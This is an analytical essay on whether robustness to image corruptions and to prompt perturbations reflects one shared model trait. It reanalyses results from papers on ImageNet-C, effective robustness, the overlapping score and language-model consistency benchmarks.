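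They describe the result as approximately one significant dimension of robustness beyond ImageNet accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for a shared trait, but its strength depends on how much of the variance that dimension explains, which the paper charts without giving a number. If the paper's 23 metrics were unrelated and had equal variance, the largest component across 39 models would still explain about an eighth of the variance by chance. A real first component would beat chance whether it explained 20% or 80% of the variance, but only 80% would justify replacing the metrics with one score.

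The test has three other limits. A component can have weights of both signs, so it could also come from models that do well on one metric and badly on another. A second component that fails to beat chance with 39 models might beat it with 200. The result also depends on the choice of metrics. The total of 23 matches the eight datasets plus the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, and if those are the 23, most of them are measured on altered copies of the same photographs.

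The amount of training data may also explain the component. In a separate experiment, Djolonga and colleagues trained one large network on sets of 1 million to 13 million images. Moving from the smallest set and shortest training to the largest set and ten times as many steps cut errors by 20 to 30% on the robustness datasets, with the smallest gains on frames from YouTube videos. Several of the 39 models had trained on such large collections. The shuffling test also treats related models as separate data points.

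Djolonga and colleagues also tested what an aggregate robustness score adds. The models' average robustness correlated at 0.73 with their accuracy on 19 new tasks after a little extra training. When they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the average, the correlation fell to 0.12. Someone choosing a model to adapt to a new task would have learned almost nothing from the average beyond what they could learn from ImageNet accuracy.

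### Effective robustness

In the same year, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, gave the accuracy adjustment a name and applied it to 204 models. Effective robustness is

ρ = A_2 − β(A_1),

where A_1 is accuracy on the standard test, A_2 is accuracy on the shifted test, and β(A_1) is the shifted accuracy of a typical model with standard accuracy A_1. They estimated β from 78 standard models, meaning models trained on ImageNet without any special effort at robustness. The fit is a straight line after a logit transformation, which replaces each accuracy p with log(p/(1 − p)) and so stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

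In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted test, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. If typical models with 80% standard accuracy score 68% on the shifted test, and typical models with 90% score 80%, the first model's effective robustness is +7 points and the second's is −4.

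This resembles the residual that Djolonga and colleagues used, except that the line is fitted only to standard models, so models built for robustness can lie above or below it without affecting the fit.

On ImageNetV2, the line explained essentially all of the variance in the standard models' shifted accuracy (r² of 1.00 after rounding). It explained 95% on ObjectNet and one set of video frames, and 83% on another set of video frames. This left little for a separate robustness trait to explain among standard models on these tests. Models trained on far more data were sometimes slightly above the line. In the best case on ImageNetV2, the extra data reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

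Taori and colleagues then tested whether robustness to artificial perturbations predicts robustness to new photographs. They averaged accuracy over corruptions, and separately over adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool one particular model. Among the models outside the standard group, effective robustness correlated as follows:

| Natural shift | With robustness to corruptions | With robustness to adversarial attacks |
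|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |

An average over corruptions therefore helps predict results on video frames but has almost no predictive value for ObjectNet. If models had a general robustness trait, every row should have shown sizeable positive correlations.

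Taori and colleagues limited this finding to averages and noted that individual corruptions might predict better. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others, and proposed three parameters for choosing them. The weak correlations from 2020 are therefore partly due to which corruptions were averaged.

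A model with high effective robustness isn't necessarily better either. Adversarially trained models, which see attacks computed against them during training, had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points when Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Yet among the ResNet-50 variants, the models with robustness training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ResNet-50 without it. Their accuracy on single frames was so low that even poor accuracy on neighbouring frames put them above the line. Shifted accuracy is therefore the figure a buyer needs, and researchers should report it alongside effective robustness.

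Correlation between two kinds of robustness may not mean they have a common cause. In the paper, robustness to brightness changes and to Gaussian blur correlated better than most with robustness to the new photographs, but models trained on either corruption did not gain substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

### Training on noise

By then, researchers had been running training interventions for several years. They trained one model on a corruption and an otherwise identical model without it, then tested both on other corruptions.

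*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reported that training with Gaussian noise badly hurt accuracy under severe fog and severe contrast changes. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, using CIFAR-10-C, a version of the corruption benchmark with small images in ten classes. Accuracies below are percentages, and those under corruption are averages over the five severities. The last column comes from many models, each trained on all the corruptions except the one it was tested on.

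| Test images | Standard training | Trained with Gaussian noise | Trained on all other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 95.5 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 88.1 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 90.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 90.2 |

Training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy by 25 points under another kind of noise and by 24 points under glass blur, but lowered it by 18 points under fog and by 25 points under contrast changes. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 45% to 70% under Gaussian noise and fell from 57% to 47% under fog.

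Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of coarse patterns, such as a gradual change from dark to light, and fine ones, such as the texture of fur. Noise adds a lot of fine variation, and many blurs remove or change fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect the coarse patterns. A model trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail, which both noise and blur make unreliable, and more on coarse patterns, which fog makes unreliable.

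They also tested this explanation, and it partly failed. They trained a model on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, which should have helped with fog if frequencies were all that mattered. Instead, accuracy fell from 74% to 46% under the most severe fog, and it also fell under the mildest. They suggest that this happened because photographs carry most of their content in coarse patterns, so a model can't learn to ignore those as easily as it ignores fine detail. Training on one perturbation may therefore not help with another, even if the two are similar on a measurable property.

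The results also show how much depends on the way the average is computed. Yin and colleagues scored each model by its average accuracy over the fifteen corruptions and by mCE, with the standard model in place of AlexNet as the yardstick:

| Training | Average accuracy under corruption | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.3 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 82.9 | 98 |
| Adversarial | 81.0 | 108 |
| AutoAugment | 86.1 | 64 |

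The adversarially trained model is more robust than the standard model in the first column but less robust in the second. Under glass blur, its accuracy was 23 points higher and its error rate was 0.46 times the standard model's. Under fog, its accuracy was 17 points lower, but its error rate was 2.7 times the standard model's because the standard model made few errors there. The gain under blur therefore counts for more than the loss under fog when points are averaged, but for less when ratios are averaged.

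Models trained on a wider variety of changes did better. AutoAugment applies a mixture of image changes during training, and Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark tests those. The model still improved on every corruption except pixelation. The models trained on every corruption except the one being tested improved on 12 of the 13 corruptions for which the experiment was possible, with brightness the exception. This is encouraging for robustness to unseen corruptions, but it is weaker evidence of a general trait than it looks, because the tested corruption could closely resemble those used in training. The model tested on shot noise, for example, had trained on impulse and speckle noise.

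Taori and colleagues repeated the one-corruption test on ImageNet with several copies of ResNet-50. The gains sometimes carried over to other corruptions, but overall the models became robust only to the corruptions in their training data. There was also some transfer to YTBB-Robust, a set of natural video frames, where training on JPEG compression raised accuracy by 6.3 points and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. The benefit was not consistent across the other natural shifts.

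A combination of two training methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, did better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Its effective robustness there was 11.2 points, so training on artificially altered images can help with some natural shifts.

### The overlapping score

The benefit of training on one corruption can transfer partially to another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 experiment by Vasiljevic and colleagues as evidence that training on one blur is not enough to cope with other blurs. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, cite the same experiment as evidence that training on camera-shake blur helps with defocus blur, and vice versa. Both interpretations can be right if training on one blur recovers some of the accuracy lost to the other.

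Laugros and colleagues turned that part into a number. For each model they compute a robustness score R_c, its accuracy under corruption c divided by its clean accuracy, which is 1 minus the relative drop. They then train three copies of one network: a standard model on clean images, model 1 with corruption 1 in its training data, and model 2 with corruption 2. The overlapping score is the average of two ratios, with any negative average set to zero:

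- the gain in R_2 from training on corruption 1, divided by the gain in R_2 from training on corruption 2
- the gain in R_1 from training on corruption 2, divided by the gain in R_1 from training on corruption 1

Each gain is relative to the standard model. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption is as good as training on the other, and a score of 0 means no net benefit when both directions are combined.

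Here is an invented example in which all three models have 80% clean accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy under corruption 1 | Accuracy under corruption 2 | R_1 | R_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trained on corruption 1 | 72 | 56 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Trained on corruption 2 | 48 | 72 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Training on corruption 1 raises R_2 by 0.2, half of the 0.4 gained by training on corruption 2. Training on corruption 2 raises R_1 by 0.1, a quarter of the 0.4 gained by training on corruption 1. The overlapping score is the average of these two fractions, (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375.

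Averaging and cutting off at zero both lose information. If training on corruption 2 lowered accuracy under corruption 1 from 40% to 24%, the second ratio would be −0.5 and the score would be 0, even though training on corruption 1 helps with corruption 2. The score would also be 0 if training on each corruption lowered accuracy under the other. Since noise training does harm fog accuracy, reporting the two signed ratios separately would be more useful.

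The ratios are also unstable for mild corruptions. In Yin and colleagues' results, the standard model keeps 98.6% of its clean accuracy under brightness changes, so training on brightness can hardly improve R. A small error in measuring that gain would change the ratio a lot.

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and two network designs. They trained thirty models, one for each combination of corruption and design, and corrupted half of the images in each training batch. The two designs gave very similar results, which is some reassurance because each model was trained only once. The three noises overlapped strongly, and noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped significantly with one another. This fits the frequency explanation, since all of them damage fine texture.

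These overlaps mean that ImageNet-C in effect counts some kinds of robustness several times. Laugros and colleagues split the benchmark into the eight corruptions that overlap most (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They also looked for corruptions that ImageNet-C misses, and found two with no overlap with any of the fifteen. "Border" paints over the edge of the image in one shade, and "obstruction" covers a randomly placed square. They then tested a standard ResNet-50 and four versions that earlier research had made robust to ImageNet-C. The entries are corruption errors, so lower is better:

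| Model | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

DeepAugment improves on the standard model by 22 points on the overlapping corruptions and by 10 on the other seven. It is the most robust model in the table on any average over ImageNet-C, but the least robust of the five on border (60 against the standard model's 53) and obstruction (72 against 63). SIN+IN and ANT are also worse than the standard model on both. AugMix is slightly better than the standard model on border and equal on obstruction, so a model can gain on ImageNet-C without getting worse on these two.

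Hendrycks and Dietterich had expected a better ImageNet-C score to indicate a general gain in robustness. That expectation fails for three of these four models when part of the image is covered. The comparison doesn't establish why, but developers had used ImageNet-C as a reference while designing AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment, and may have improved only what they measured.

Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already there. Such a benchmark would cover a wider range of corruptions and wouldn't count noise three times. But an average over corruptions chosen to have nothing in common can't measure a common trait. It would summarize performance across that range, and its usefulness would depend entirely on whether it weights each corruption appropriately for the intended use.

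### When transfer and correlation part

Laugros and colleagues define two corruptions as overlapping when networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other. They estimate this overlap by measuring whether training on one corruption improves robustness to the other. The correlation and the training benefit will often occur together, but neither implies the other.

Drops under two corruptions can correlate across models even when training on one corruption gives no robustness to the other. Existing models may differ in the general trait R, which makes their drops under blur and obstruction correlate, while training on blurred images may shrink only e_f for blur, the part specific to blur. If training on obstruction is just as specific, the overlapping score is zero, however high the correlation among the original models. The brightness finding of Taori and colleagues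 fits this pattern.

Transfer can also occur without correlation. Yin and colleagues found that noise training raised accuracy under glass blur by 24 points. If none of the models in a collection were trained on noise, noise training doesn't differ between them, so it can't contribute to a correlation. The drops under noise and glass blur might then be unrelated across those models, even though noise training would help with both.

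Adding models produced by training interventions to the sample also changes the correlation between corruptions. Across the five ResNet-50 versions in the table above, errors on the eight overlapping corruptions correlate at 0.84 with errors on the other seven, but at −0.56 with errors on border and −0.72 with errors on obstruction. Errors on border and obstruction correlate with each other at 0.95. Five related models are far too few for firm estimates, but all five started from the same architecture, so the negative signs come from developers' choices about training. A sample of standard networks with widely different accuracies could easily give positive signs for the same corruptions, because better networks tend to make fewer errors on all corruptions.

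The correlation across models thus depends on which models are in the sample. A developer deciding what to put into the training data needs the training test instead, with several training runs of each model to separate the effect of the data from chance. The results should also include clean accuracy, because R_c rises when a model's clean accuracy falls and its corrupted accuracy stays the same.

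A failed transfer is also weaker evidence against a general trait than it may seem, because another kind of training might improve the trait even though this one did not. In Djolonga and colleagues' experiments, larger training sets reduced errors on all the robustness datasets, but they also raised ordinary accuracy.

Later work has mostly confirmed the 2019 findings. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, trained a network on one corruption at a time, at the highest severity, and tested it on the others. Training on a corruption tended to help with similar ones, but corruptions from different families could offset each other's gains.

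They also compared how the training changed the networks' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for each corruption. They measured each change from a common starting point and removed the part that points in the same direction as ordinary training on clean images. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the remaining changes, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For the same corruption on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the similarity was always above 0.5 and sometimes reached 0.8. For different corruptions, it was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2.

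The similarities suggest that most of what a network learns from a corruption is specific to that corruption and its close relatives, with a small shared part. If training on any corruption mainly strengthened one general trait, the weight changes for different corruptions should have been much more alike. The shared part could be larger than 0.1 to 0.2 implies, because Cai and colleagues removed the clean-training direction, and with it any component of robustness that also comes from ordinary training. Accuracy under unseen corruptions remains the more direct evidence, since similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour.

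## Language models: are all rewordings the same test?

Blur, noise and fog change different things about a photograph, so a classifier can easily be robust to one and fragile to another. Text perturbations such as paraphrases, typos and stray tabs look more alike. They all leave the question answerable, and their effects on the model may just be small and random. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's robustness on a task follows from how well it performs that task, and that different perturbation types act largely as interchangeable noise. If both claims hold, a separate robustness score is almost redundant, because accuracy predicts it and testing any one perturbation type can replace testing the others.

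### Consistency across 24 versions

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. The hardest was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question came in 24 versions, which combined:

- two paraphrases of the instructions
- two or four solved examples in the prompt
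- no noise, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, or a random string at both ends
- two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's output is

Their main measure of robustness is consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in all 24 versions. A question counts as inconsistent even if only one of the 24 answers differs.

They plotted consistency against accuracy for 54 pairs of a model and a dataset. A straight line explains 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, for example, all nine models had an accuracy of 95% to 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. They conclude that models will become robust on their own as they master more tasks, and that researchers can spend less effort measuring robustness separately.

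### How accuracy forces consistency

Some of this relationship is arithmetic. If a model scores 95% on each of two versions of a test, it misses 5% of the questions in each, so it must answer at least 90% correctly in both versions. For an accuracy a above one half, this minimum is 2a − 1, which falls to zero at 50%.

With 24 versions, the guarantee is 1 − 24(1 − a), which is only 28% at 97% accuracy and zero below about 96%. The IMDB models were far more consistent than that, so the guarantee alone doesn't explain their results.

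Unless average accuracy is close to 100%, models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how consistently they answer reworded questions. For example, two hypothetical models could both average 75% on a set of questions with 24 versions each. The first answers every version of three-quarters of the questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer to every version of each remaining question, so it is consistent on all of them. The second answers 18 of the 24 versions of every question correctly, so it is consistent on none.

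Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline that resembles the second model. It assumes that every version of every question has the same chance of a correct answer, so a model with 97% accuracy would get all 24 versions of a question right with probability 0.97²⁴, or 48%. The real models beat this baseline by an average of 43 points on IMDB and 63 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. But they would beat it on any test that mixes easy and hard questions, because their errors would be concentrated on the hard ones. The comparison rules out completely random errors, which few people would have expected.

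Accurate models can also be more consistent for a less trivial reason. Suppose rewording shifts how strongly a model favours the right answer, and the shifts are equally large for a weak model and a strong one. If the strength of preference is normally distributed over questions and correlates at 0.9 between two wordings, a model with 50% accuracy switches between right and wrong on 14% of the questions. A model with 95% accuracy switches on about 4%, because fewer of its answers are close calls. Users therefore get more stable answers from the stronger model, which supports the practical side of the argument, but the model need not be any less sensitive to wording.

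### Datasets or models

The 92.4% mostly reflects which tasks are easy. It comes from points that differ in both model and dataset, and a quick calculation from the paper's accuracy table shows that about 87% of the variance in accuracy lies between datasets and only 13% between models on the same dataset. So the line would still explain 87% of the variance if every model had the same consistency on a given dataset and that consistency followed the dataset's average accuracy.

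Accuracy can be a poor guide to how consistent different models are on the same dataset. On BoolQ, OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differ by one point in accuracy, but the larger one is consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite this pair as a sign that models can differ in inherent robustness, though they consider such differences modest compared with the overall trend.

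They also reanalysed ToRR, a benchmark of ten datasets about reading tables. Robustness and performance correlate at 0.91 there, again with datasets as the data points. The paper lists results for 14 models on two of these datasets, which is enough to compute correlations across models:

| Dataset | Correlation of performance with robustness, 14 models | After leaving out |
|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | 0.98 | 0.73 without the three Mistral models |
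| FinQA | −0.11 | 0.61 without Llama 3.1 8B |

The three Mistral models are the weakest on WikiTableQuestions, so the 0.98 depends heavily on one developer's models. On FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest accuracy (4%) and the highest robustness (63%). ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's score on a question varies between versions, and the score doesn't vary at all if the model fails every version. Anyone who uses consistency as a robustness score should therefore report the share of questions a model gets consistently right.

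### Small average effects

The claim about interchangeable noise rests mainly on an analysis of variance, which estimates how much each experimental factor contributes to the variation in scores. Most of the factors (paraphrase, noise, solved examples and temperature) had no significant effect on accuracy, and none explained more than about 0.5% of the variance. ToRR likewise found no perturbation that was consistently harder than the others.

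A perturbation that explains only a small share of the variance can still lower accuracy noticeably, because single answers are either right or wrong and so vary a great deal. For example, a perturbation that lowers accuracy from 75% to 70% explains only 0.3% of the variance in single answers. The largest effect in the analysis, on the RewardBench dataset, corresponds to a standard deviation of about three points between prompt variants.

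The analysis also pools all nine models. If tabs lowered one model's score by five points and raised another's by five, the average effect would be zero, yet tabs would matter a lot for choosing between the two. Whether perturbations are interchangeable for comparing models depends on how each model responds to each one, which a pooled average can't show.

### Eight models, four kinds of perturbation

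In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered existing benchmarks and tested six open-weight models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report results for each model separately. The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most damaging perturbation in its group.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or newlines | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase | Average |
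|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, loses the least to padding and the most to paraphrase. Llama 3.1 8B does the reverse. The six correlations between pairs of columns run from −0.53 (padding and paraphrase) to 0.62 (padding and added context). With eight models, none is statistically significant, so we can't conclude that the groups are unrelated, but nothing in the table suggests one shared trait.

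Models differ far more under padding than under paraphrase, so padding dominates the average column. The average drop correlates at 0.88 with the padding drop but at −0.16 with the paraphrase drop. A buyer who picks the model with the lowest average drop is therefore largely picking the one least affected by stray quotation marks and newlines.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Even a low swap rate per pair can produce this figure, because a ranking of six models contains 15 pairs and one swapped pair is enough to change it. If each pair had an independent 6.5% chance of swapping, the ranking would change 63% of the time. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so the figure may also include nearly tied models that would have changed order if the same prompts had been run again.

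The rank correlations are more informative. With no solved examples in the prompt, model rankings before and after padding with quotation marks or newlines had a Spearman correlation of only 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six models gives 0.94, so splitting and spacing moved one or two pairs, while padding changed the order much more. This suggests that the perturbations aren't interchangeable, although padding may just be a stronger form of the same noise.

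Dose alone doesn't explain the table, though. If padding were simply stronger than paraphrase, GPT-5 would lose more to padding too. The type of perturbation also mattered when Romanou and colleagues increased the dose for two large models. Accuracy fell fairly steadily with more typos and sharply with more quotation marks, but extra spaces and newlines had little effect.

They also tested whether a more accurate way of answering is more robust too. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, and the average drop under three word-level perturbations shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Accuracy and robustness improved together, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would predict, but the gain in robustness was small.

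*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models on altered text. In the smallest GPT-2, replacing 30% of the words and replacing 30% of the tokens (the units in which a model reads text) changed the generated output by similar amounts, but replacing tokens lowered the probability the model assigned to the text much more. Different perturbations also changed its internal activations in different ways. This is only weak evidence that perturbations aren't interchangeable in current models. The models tested were small, and the perturbations, some of which were random replacements, often destroyed the text's meaning.

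### Interactions between model and perturbation

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether the effect of a perturbation depends on the model. The study used four model families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), three datasets with correct answers and three surveys of opinions or values. It measured consistency as the share of a question's versions that produced the most common answer. This is more lenient than requiring all versions to agree, since 23 matching answers out of 24 score 0.96 instead of zero.

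| Perturbation | Datasets with correct answers | Opinion surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling noise | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent wording | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Consistency is lower on the surveys throughout, but the gap is less than a point for synonyms and 16 points for option order. Perturbation interacted significantly with both model and dataset (p < 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for each). Kamal and colleagues conclude that robustness is not a single model trait and that researchers shouldn't report it as one global score.

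That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. An interaction means that the gap between models changes from one perturbation to another, which can happen even if the drops correlate perfectly. If one model loses 1 point to synonyms and 10 to option order, and another loses 2 and 20, the gap grows from 1 point to 10, but the second model is twice as fragile under both. In the one-trait formula, the weights w_f differ between perturbations, while R alone accounts for the differences between models. We could rule out a shared trait only if the order of the models changed or their relative drops varied irregularly. Kamal and colleagues find that Qwen is generally the most stable model family under option order, but four model families are too few to estimate a correlation.

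The option-order result also needs checking. The most common answer to a question appears at least as often as the correct one, so average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy. A consistency of 0.485 therefore means that the models' average accuracy across the different orders was at most 48.5%. The questions came from a science test, an easy test of cultural knowledge, and MMLU. All nine of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' models scored at least 70% on MMLU, though Kamal and colleagues may have used smaller models.

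Such a low value could reflect a severe preference for certain positions, or it could come from the scoring. Kamal and colleagues say they mapped substituted labels back to the original options, but they don't mention doing this for shuffled options. If they compared shuffled answers by letter, a model that correctly switched from A to C when the answer moved would count as inconsistent. Repeating the interaction tests without option order would show how much the results depend on it.

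### Synonyms and sentence structure in 23 models

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful data for correlating two kinds of rewording. They had a language model rewrite three benchmarks in two ways. The lexical version replaces words with synonyms. The syntactic version keeps the words and rearranges the sentence, for instance from active to passive. They tested 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage) and AMEGA (free-form answers about medical cases, scored out of 50 per case).

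The last column of the table is calculated from their per-model results, and the other figures are theirs. SQuAD drops are in F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Benchmark | Average lexical drop | Average syntactic drop | Correlation of model size with lexical drop | Correlation of lexical drop with syntactic drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
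| SQuAD | 3.4 | 2.7 | −0.47 | 0.17 |
| AMEGA | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.67 | 0.30 |

On MMLU, the correlation of 0.79 is weak evidence that the two rewordings test the same thing, because it depends on three tiny models with clean accuracies of 13%, 26% and 39%, which had little accuracy to lose under either rewording. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.20. With all 23 models included, adjusting for clean accuracy gives a partial correlation of 0.30, with a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.64.

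The same three models distort comparisons between tasks. Without them, lexical drops on MMLU and AMEGA correlate at 0.11. Across all 23 models, the correlation is −0.52, as if models less affected by synonyms on one test were more affected on the other.

The SQuAD results show no sign of a shared trait. When the two drops are measured by exact match instead of F1, their correlation is −0.10, even though both are calculated from the same clean score, which should raise the correlation. But the drops are noisy. Drops of about 1.9 points are on the edge of statistical significance, which implies a standard error of roughly one point, and the standard deviation of the drops across models is only 1.1 points. The measured correlation is therefore weak evidence about the true one.

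Kostić and colleagues take the positive correlation between size and drop on MMLU as a sign that larger models are less robust there, but much of the correlation arises because larger models start from higher scores and so have more to lose. Qwen3-4B drops 9.7 points from 66.0%, and Qwen3-235B drops 9.4 points from 85.5%. Guessing scores 25%, so the small model loses 24% of its margin above chance and the large one 16%. The largest Llama and Mistral models also lose a smaller share of their margin than smaller models in the same families, while in the Gemma family the share hardly changes with size. By this measure, larger models are mostly a little more robust on MMLU, which agrees with the results on SQuAD and AMEGA.

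Some synonyms may also have damaged the questions. In the paper's example, the question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", becomes "Ladder of necessities", which is a reasonable synonym in ordinary English but not the established name of the theory. If synonym replacement made about one question in six unanswerable, every model would lose about a sixth of its margin above chance, however robust it was. Models with at least 30% clean accuracy lost between 15% and 24% of that margin. Damaged questions could therefore account for much of the drop and for its correlation with size, but we would have to check the rewritten questions to know how many were damaged.

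Rankings changed less than the drops in score would suggest. Synonym substitutions lowered the models' MMLU scores by almost 8 points, yet Kendall's tau, which compares how two rankings order each pair of models, was 0.98, so only about 1% of pairs swapped order. Syntactic changes to SQuAD lowered scores by less than 3 points, but tau was 0.87 and about 6.5% of pairs swapped. At that rate, a ranking of six models would change 63% of the time.

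### Reward models

Developers train language models partly with reward models, which score candidate responses. A reward model that changes its preference because of a typo or a bullet point passes that weakness on to the language model. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how confident 26 reward models were in the better of two responses. They used five controlled changes to the prompt, such as character errors and irrelevant web links, and five stylistic changes to the responses, such as synonyms, Markdown formatting and translation.

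For each change, the effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of that loss. On the chat questions, each model's total effect size for the five controlled changes correlates across the 26 models at 0.15 with its total for the five stylistic changes. SOLAR-10.7B is by far the most vulnerable to stylistic changes but isn't vulnerable to controlled ones overall, and without it the correlation is 0.49. Spearman's rho is 0.45 even with all 26 models.

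The two kinds of vulnerability are moderately linked. This may be partly because at least twelve of the 26 models build on Llama 3 or 3.1, and most of those lose confidence under both kinds of change.

Vulnerability also depended strongly on the domain. Few perturbations did much damage in mathematics and code, but many did in chat and safety. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 was exceptionally robust on code but had significant weaknesses on safety. A reward model's score in one domain is therefore a poor substitute for testing it in another.

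Within the chat domain, the aggregate score did predict how useful a reward model was for training on perturbed data. Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low vulnerability and five with high, and trained two language models with each, one on clean data and one on perturbed data. The more vulnerable the reward model, the less often the language model trained on perturbed data beat its clean counterpart (Spearman's rho was −0.88). Picking models from the two extremes makes the correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26, and the training data contained the same types of perturbation as the audit. Still, a single score can be informative for known perturbations in a known domain, even if it doesn't measure a general trait.

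### What would reconcile the two positions

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' first claim could be true even if their second is false, because accuracy may predict consistency from task to task while perturbations still affect different models differently. The first claim has good support across datasets, so a company that wants to know whether today's models will sort film reviews reliably can learn a lot from their accuracy on film reviews. The second claim has much weaker support, because it relies on average effects and light perturbations. Romanou and colleagues' default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is a much harsher test than replacing a space with a tab. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusions to lightweight changes that preserve meaning.

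The papers also seem to disagree about saturated benchmarks, where models score near the maximum. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues expect models to become robust on these benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences in wording, and found that wording accounts for more than half of it on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest this is because the benchmarks are saturated.

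Both can be true, because one paper measures an amount and the other a share. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in every wording, 20 wrong in every wording, and 20 right in half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 70%, and wording accounts for 24% of the variance. A better model gets 92 right in every wording, 2 wrong in every wording, and 6 right in half of them. Its accuracy is 95%, and only 6 questions depend on wording instead of 20, but wording accounts for 32% of the variance. Saturation is a less convincing explanation for GPQA, where seven of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' nine models scored below 50%, and guesses that change with the wording seem more likely.

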